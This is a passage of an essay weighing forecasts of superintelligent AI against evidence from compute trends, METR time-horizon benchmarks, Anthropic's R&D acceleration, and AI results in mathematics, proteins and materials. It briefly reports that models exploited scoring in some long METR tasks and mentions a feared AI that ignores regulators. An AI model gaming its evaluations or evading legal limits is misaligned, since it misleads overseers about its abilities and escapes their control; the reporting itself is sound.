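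In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California ran the first experiment to get more energy out of fusion fuel than it put in. It fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back, but its lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is scheduled to start running on its full fuel mixture in 2039, under a plan announced in 2024, and it will not generate electricity. No fusion plant supplies a grid yet, though several private companies promise to deliver power before then.

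Part of the trouble was that the physics was less mature than it looked. Physicists in 1955 understood how nuclei fuse, but not how a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from its atoms, behaves inside a magnetic field. The plasma turned out to be unstable and to leak heat through turbulence that nobody could calculate at the time. Early reactor designs would therefore have failed Szabo's test, which the rocket designs passed.

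Fusion researchers also blame low funding, and the lack of products to sell along the way made the shortage worse. Chip makers could sell each generation of memory and use the money to develop the next, even while their chips used millions more atoms per bit than Feynman's figure. A fusion reactor that produces half the power it consumes has no customers, so governments had to pay for most of the work.

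## Will AI become capable enough? What the trends can and cannot show

Nobody has designed most of the machines that writers on godlike AI describe, so their forecasts assume that AI will become a far better engineer than any person. The main evidence for this is the trends in computing power, software and test scores. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that progress might speed up because a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines. He thought there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but disagree with "unquestionably", because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

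### The argument from trends

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, reports that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute more than tenfold a year. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run may add another factor of three.

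The paper then compares the growth of AI and human research effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the supply of chips grows about 2.5-fold, so companies could run about 25 times as many AIs each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total would multiply every year, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in under a decade.

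For this to work, the inputs have to keep growing, and the returns on them must not fall too fast as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Test scores also have to predict abilities that no test covers, such as designing a kind of machine that nobody has built.

The paper itself predicts that the inputs will grow more slowly. It estimates that training runs can become about 10,000 times larger before they reach limits on power and other supplies, which would take about six years at the present rate. The limits set by physics are much further away. If algorithms improve in proportion, effective compute would grow about ten-million-fold in a decade. The paper estimates that the gap between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4, which could answer questions about science and law, was roughly the same size. So even if the inputs keep growing, the next decade would bring roughly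 one more jump of that size, whereas the last one took four years.

Money and politics could stop the growth earlier. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. AI companies might also choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them to in September 2026.

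### When AI does the research

Good's argument is about returns. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, the answer depends on three numbers:

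- **How much algorithms improve when research effort grows.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
- **How much better algorithms raise the index.** A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which in the units of the model is 6.5.
- **How much each extra point on the index adds to research effort.** Nobody has measured this well.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1, which requires each extra point to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent. To estimate the actual increase, the economists compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per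 cent a point. The product is then a little under 0.6, so progress would slow down if companies stopped adding chips and people.

As Cunningham and colleagues say, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would make the loop even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. On their numbers, a model 16 points better would have to make researchers about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026 Anthropic staff using its best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive. That model is newer than Opus 4.8 and presumably scores higher, so it would have to raise productivity by more than that to reach the threshold. The claims also came from informal polls and interviews, and a worker can finish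 tasks much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

Two of the economists, in a note for METR (2026), say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The present pace of progress doesn't settle whether one will happen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI could improve quickly without a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement, and that the loop could become self-sustaining before anyone notices progress speeding up.

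There is some direct evidence that returns fall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours of work. According to The Decoder, six AI models that METR set to work on the contest, with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions.

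### How much faster Anthropic is going

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. The company had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true, because if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster.

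Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate, after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also about two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and was confident that training compute had not started growing faster.

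The two organisations were closer than their public statements suggest. In August Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

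Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell by how much. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, who thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with no other change in pace. METR adds that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

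Even if METR is right, a doubled pace means a decade's progress takes five years. This is a large change, but an intelligence explosion would need the pace to keep rising.

### What the scores measure

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026. That is slightly less than the 17 or so points expected if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year (4.5 times 3) and each tenfold increase adds 15 points. The steady rise therefore depends on effective compute multiplying every year. If it grew only fivefold a year, the average projected in the Forethought paper for the coming decade, the index would rise by about 10 points a year.

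Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say how much better a model is when it scores 14 points more, because no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but one point on a test may stand for a tiny improvement or a huge one. A higher score is usually evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how many times better. This makes it hard to establish either that AI is "improving exponentially" or that it is "hitting a wall".

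METR tries to measure AI capability in a unit people understand, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, several times each, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

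METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and the shape of the fitted curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring.

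Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the first years after GPT-4 was easier than it looks on the chart. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this doesn't explain away the later growth.

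In November 2026 METR published results for much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

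Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that ordinary work is much messier than the tests. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

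Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement while broad ones improved slowly. An AI might then be superhuman at mathematics and programming, where work can be checked, but no better than today's engineers at deciding what a new kind of factory should look like, which takes judgement.

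### From 16 hours to a century

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Extending the trend to a century of work means reaching 200,000 hours, assuming a person works 2,000 hours a year. That is 12,500 times as long as a 16-hour horizon, or about 13.6 doublings. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, an AI would have an even chance of completing a century's work by late 2030, four and a half years after March 2026. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take eight years, until early 2034.

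This calculation shows how fast the trend is, but it isn't a forecast. Its endpoint is about 10,000 times longer than the longest horizon measured so far. Reaching it would take nearly fourteen more doublings, and the horizon has doubled only about eight times since GPT-4. Nobody could check the result either, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and no one has spent a century on a single task.

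Success half the time is also a low standard for building anything. If a project had ten stages that all had to work, and each had a 50 per cent chance, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours implies a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes. Even a 50 per cent horizon of a century would imply a 99 per cent horizon of only about a year and a half.

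A century of one person's work is only a year's work for a hundred engineers. Genewein and colleagues propose a much higher threshold for superintelligence, the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. That comes to at least 200 million hours, ten doublings beyond one person's century. Those experts would also divide up the work, correct each other and change the plan when a part failed. A large project consists of many connected tasks, and METR's test doesn't measure how well AIs would handle the connections.

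The calculation could also overestimate how long this will take. It assumes a constant doubling time, but METR notes that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. Companies can run many copies of a model at once, so together they might complete a century's work long before any one copy could do it alone.

### Objections to the whole idea

Some critics think the trends measure the wrong thing. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not one scale. No scientist can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at most things people are good at. Kelly expects AIs to be like this too, with each design giving up some abilities to gain others, so "smarter than humans" would have no clear meaning.

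Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and the gap between programming and judgement in METR's results fits his view. But the claims about godlike AI don't depend on such a scale. They require machines that are better than people at the kinds of thinking used in engineering, and these could be many specialised systems working together. Kelly compares AIs to industrial machines, none of which beats an average person at everything, though as a class they beat people at every physical feat. A class of AIs that did the same for thinking would meet the requirement.

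Kelly also asks why the capability ceiling, the most that any AI could do, shouldn't be close to human ability. It might be, but that would be a coincidence, because the human brain evolved to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a computer has neither restriction.

Kelly's other complaint, that the inputs to AI grow exponentially while its performance rises by steps, has held up well. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil answered that each equal step in ability takes an exponential increase in computing and complexity. The Epoch index fits this pattern. Kelly also said in 2017 that no measure of AI performance was doubling, but METR's horizon does double. That horizon is measured in human working time, however, and Lewis would object to treating that as ability.

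In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker makes a simpler objection, that exponential trends end. This is widely accepted, and the Forethought paper estimates when this one will slow down. The dispute is about how capable AI will be by then. Becker's point is a good reason to distrust extrapolating four orders of magnitude past the data, but it doesn't show that the trend will stop before AI surpasses people.

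Other critics doubt the present technology. Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence and thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that these models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

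Defenders can answer that companies now train models with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, and it has produced large gains in programming and mathematics. It works less well when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research, and the latest models are weak at such tasks. The defenders' best hope is that AI itself will solve this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise test scores might discover algorithms that learn from very little data, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. They also think AI agents may be bad at making this kind of breakthrough.

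### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. Metaculus is a website where volunteers publicly record their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. Jack Clark, whose forecast Cunningham and colleagues cite, is a co-founder of Anthropic.

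| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI that could build its own successor unaided | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

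The strict definition requires an AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that before 2100 was 80 per cent. Most of these events only mark where Good's intelligence explosion might begin, and none is the arrival of an AI that could surround a star with collectors. The year 2040 also appears in discussions of superintelligence, but Axios' *First look* explains that it comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until then.

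Several recent forecasts about the speed of AI research have been too low. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. If the index tracks effective compute as closely as Cunningham and colleagues assume, growth at 1.9 times the old rate would put Anthropic almost halfway to a tripling with about three years left. However, this is one company, and the figure relies on models it hasn't released.

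## Is intelligence what is missing? Experiments, waiting and materials

Even if AI becomes as capable as the boldest of these forecasters expect, it will shorten only the delays that thinking can shorten. Some inventions are late because nobody has had the right idea, but a cleverer engineer would still have to wait a month for a crystal to grow, ten years for an accelerator to be built or for a regulator to give permission. Most projects involve both kinds of delay, so how much AI can speed them up depends on how much of each there is.

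### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on computers with many processors. Some steps in a program have to run one after another, so extra processors don't speed them up, and those steps eventually take up most of the running time. By the same arithmetic, if waiting makes up a fraction *w* of a research project, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

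Suppose an invention would take people 20 years, with 16 years of thinking and 4 years of waiting for physical processes. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would need 1.6 years for the thinking and the same 4 years for the waiting. It would finish in 5.6 years, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the waiting would still take 4 years, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

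| Waiting, as a share of the project | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |

Once AI thinks a hundred times faster than people, the share of research time spent waiting matters far more than any further gain in thinking speed. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the original century.

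The law assumes that the amount of waiting stays fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer experiments. Experiments that build on each other's results have to run in order, so 200 week-long rounds take nearly four years. If better planning cut that to 20 rounds, the work would take less than five months. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence and technology is about how far thinking can reduce the number or length of these rounds.

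*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 note from Forethought, applies an economic formula for partly interchangeable inputs to AI research, where the inputs are thinking and the computing power for experiments. If one is a poor substitute for the other, an unlimited supply of "God-like AIs" would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Forethought ultimately doesn't find this objection to an explosion convincing. A thirtyfold speedup would still be extraordinary, but the calculation shows how a shortage of one input can limit the value of an infinite amount of another.

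### Yudkowsky and Soares: fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence running on existing hardware would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If Anyone Builds It notes that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. A day would feel like 27 years to a mind running at 10,000 times our speed, and a bacterial culture that takes a week to grow would seem to take nearly two centuries.

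If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that an advanced AI would sometimes have to wait. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster.

But they think the comparison exaggerates the problem, because a fast thinker can also find ways to reduce the waiting. It might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or run many unreliable tests side by side. It might combine several experiments and think longer to untangle the results. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one at a time, it could order a single bacterium engineered to make them all. If it still couldn't tell which of ten theories was right, it could build a device that works under any of them.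 People already do some of this when tests are expensive. Engineers test software constantly, but they plan a space probe for years and fill it with instruments they can reprogram from Earth.

Einstein's general theory of relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of thinking ahead of the evidence. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data at the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say the eight-year wait for that test did not delay any real progress. Einstein completed the theory only in 1915, so the eight years must start from 1911, when he made an earlier prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct size, and he corrected it by further reasoning before anyone had measured the effect, which supports their view.

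Astronomers, however, had detected the oddity in Mercury's orbit using observations going back to 1697. Einstein needed no new experiments because they had already spent generations measuring. A superintelligence would have similar records in any mature science, but nobody has them for machines built from diamond, so it might have to start collecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that kind of engineering to be "mostly like a cognitive challenge", with a fairly short testing phase. Their website presents this as a best guess, and the book's takeover story does not rely on it.

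They also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and finished in 13. That is a modest gain, but most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and machines, so researchers removed much of the delay once they had the tools.

### Amodei: diminishing returns

Dario Amodei takes a position between the extremes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect them to transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence is worth less when something else is scarce. He names five things that could be scarce or fixed:

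- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and superintelligent physicists might do little better until they had built a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex to untangle, and in a chaotic one even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead.
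- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and a reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws limit what anyone can do, including how densely chips can be packed.

All but the last of these limits can loosen with time. A clever enough AI might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or speed up the building of the accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up requires AI to cut the waiting to less than a tenth of the time the work would otherwise take.

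He is optimistic because he thinks a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that people could often have made them earlier. He points to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they first saw it in the 1980s. But all biologists had seen in the 1980s was some odd repeated DNA. They worked out in 2005 that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and to do that they needed databases of viral genes that hardly existed in the 1980s. Even a genius in 1987 would therefore have had to spend some of those 25 years waiting for data.

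Unlike the other four constraints, those from people depend partly on whether the AI obeys the law. Amodei assumes an AI that does, and that waits for trials to finish. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would ignore regulators, but this would not make cells grow faster.

Amodei has kept to this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats the same definition of powerful AI, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In remarks to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*).

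### Narayanan and Kapoor: learning by doing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In slides of the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. A better model speeds up the first stage, but companies find a product's faults by putting it into use, and they can't do that much faster than their customers will tolerate.

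Self-driving cars are the essay's clearest example. Driverless cars finished a desert race in 2005, but it took another 15 years before the public in one part of Arizona could hail a driverless taxi. Developers had to gather experience on real roads gradually because mistakes could kill people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which summarizes the essay, explains that tests of AI mostly miss this kind of difficulty.

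Interest in the essay rose in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who had changed sides because of one model had probably misunderstood the thesis. They called their view almost a tautology and said the opposite view seems just as obvious to the people who hold it.

Their argument is strong for products that people must trust and adopt, such as medicines and cars. It is weaker for an AI that runs its own laboratory and doesn't need customers. Such an AI would still have to learn from its failures, but it could go through them much faster than a taxi company can.

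### Mathematics

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the biggest speed-ups in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. If that is right, AI's record should be weaker in fields that need more experiments, which offers a way to test these views.

Mathematicians need no experiments. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that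 computing very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

Nobody has checked most of this work independently. About 42 per cent of the main results have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

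Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the code states the problem mathematicians meant. OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying its answer. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

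If most of the results hold up, these problems had gone unsolved largely for lack of thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The slow part is now human understanding. Experts normally take months or years to review a major result. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that AI could slow science down by producing papers faster than researchers can absorb them.

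An AI using the mathematics for its own engineering could skip much of that wait, since the proof would only have to be correct, not readable. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI's models produced two more major proofs on 16 and 18 October and that each had a Lean version a day later.

### Protein structure

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

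For many proteins, AlphaFold's predictions do replace experiments. But DeepMind trained the model on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades and stored in a public database. AlphaFold has now produced more than a thousand predictions for each measured structure. Without those measurements, DeepMind would have had the same computing power but nothing to train it on. AlphaFold therefore supports both the claim that good reasoning can extract far more from existing data and Amodei's warning about fields where the data is missing.

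Knowing a protein's shape is also only one step towards a medicine. In 2024 the structural biologist Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found errors even in parts rated high-confidence. They concluded that the predictions are useful hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. Drug developers still have to test whether a molecule works and is safe, in trials that take years.

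### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of the model spent 21 hours searching a database and found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* adds that they narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One had a row of short DNA repeats beside it, much like CRISPR. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

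The headline about a gene-editing tool overstates the finding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the system's function is unknown. Human scientists did the laboratory work, which confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Claude's contribution was apparently to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of a larger system. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

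Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the team had worked on the system for four years without publishing. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists have no access to that input.

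Outsiders can't tell whether Mestre is right to suspect that the 21 hours leave out part of four years of human work, or whether Anthropic is right and Claude saved weeks or months of searching. Either way, noticing the system was the quick part. CRISPR was at a similar stage in 1987, when biologists had seen the repeats but didn't know what they were for. The gene-editing tool came in 2012. AI may greatly shorten that interval, but people or robots will still have to do experiments to find out what the new system does.

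### New materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. It proposed 2.2 million structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures. GNoME calculates whether a crystal would break down into other compounds at absolute zero, which gives little information about how to make it or what it would be good for. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

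A second paper, published the same day, dealt with making materials. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products with X-rays, while software chose the next recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues then examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

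Most of the mistaken identifications had the same cause. The predictions gave each element its own fixed places in the crystal, but in a furnace similar atoms often swap places, which produces a disordered material that chemists may already know. The same problem came up with MatterGen, a Microsoft model published in 2025 that designs materials to have a chosen property. Its team asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and made a compound that measured 169, a respectable result. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was a disordered one known since 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data.

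In all three projects, computers suggested candidates far faster than people could establish what they had made and whether it was useful. Better reasoning would fix some of this, since more careful analysis caught the errors in data the A-Lab already had. Better simulations might also predict the disorder. But the A-Lab's robots worked around the clock and still tested only about three or four targets a day. At that rate, testing GNoME's 380,000 candidates would take roughly 300 years, so doing it quickly would require hundreds of such laboratories or a much better way of choosing which candidates to test. The designs for atomically precise manufacturing require even more control over the position of each atom, and experiments on building diamond that way have so far failed.

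## How fast could it be built? Factories that build factories

Hundreds of robotic laboratories would be a huge expense today, but a small one for an industry in which robots build the laboratories, more robots, and the mines and power stations that supply them. Every large physical claim about godlike AI depends on an industry like this, which starts small and keeps doubling its output as machines make more machines. Nobody expects ordinary factories to make enough solar collectors to surround the Sun, for example.

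A claim about how fast industry could grow should include a doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as industrial output takes to double. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion.

### Forty-four doublings

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 1.9 × 10¹³ times the 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses. Growing from our current power use to the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings (2⁴⁴ is 1.8 × 10¹³). At one doubling a year, that would take 44 years, compared with about 1,500 years at 2 per cent annual growth.

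The table shows some other speeds. The figure for world output comes from Open Philanthropy, and those for robots, consumer goods and rats come from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

| Doubling time | What doubles this fast | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | An economy growing by 2 per cent a year | about 1,500 years |
| 19 years | World economic output, 2000 to 2019 | about 840 years |
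| 6 years | The world's robots, at the last count | about 260 years |
| 2 years | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during their booms | 88 years |
| 1 year | No whole economy so far | 44 years |
| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions | 5 years |

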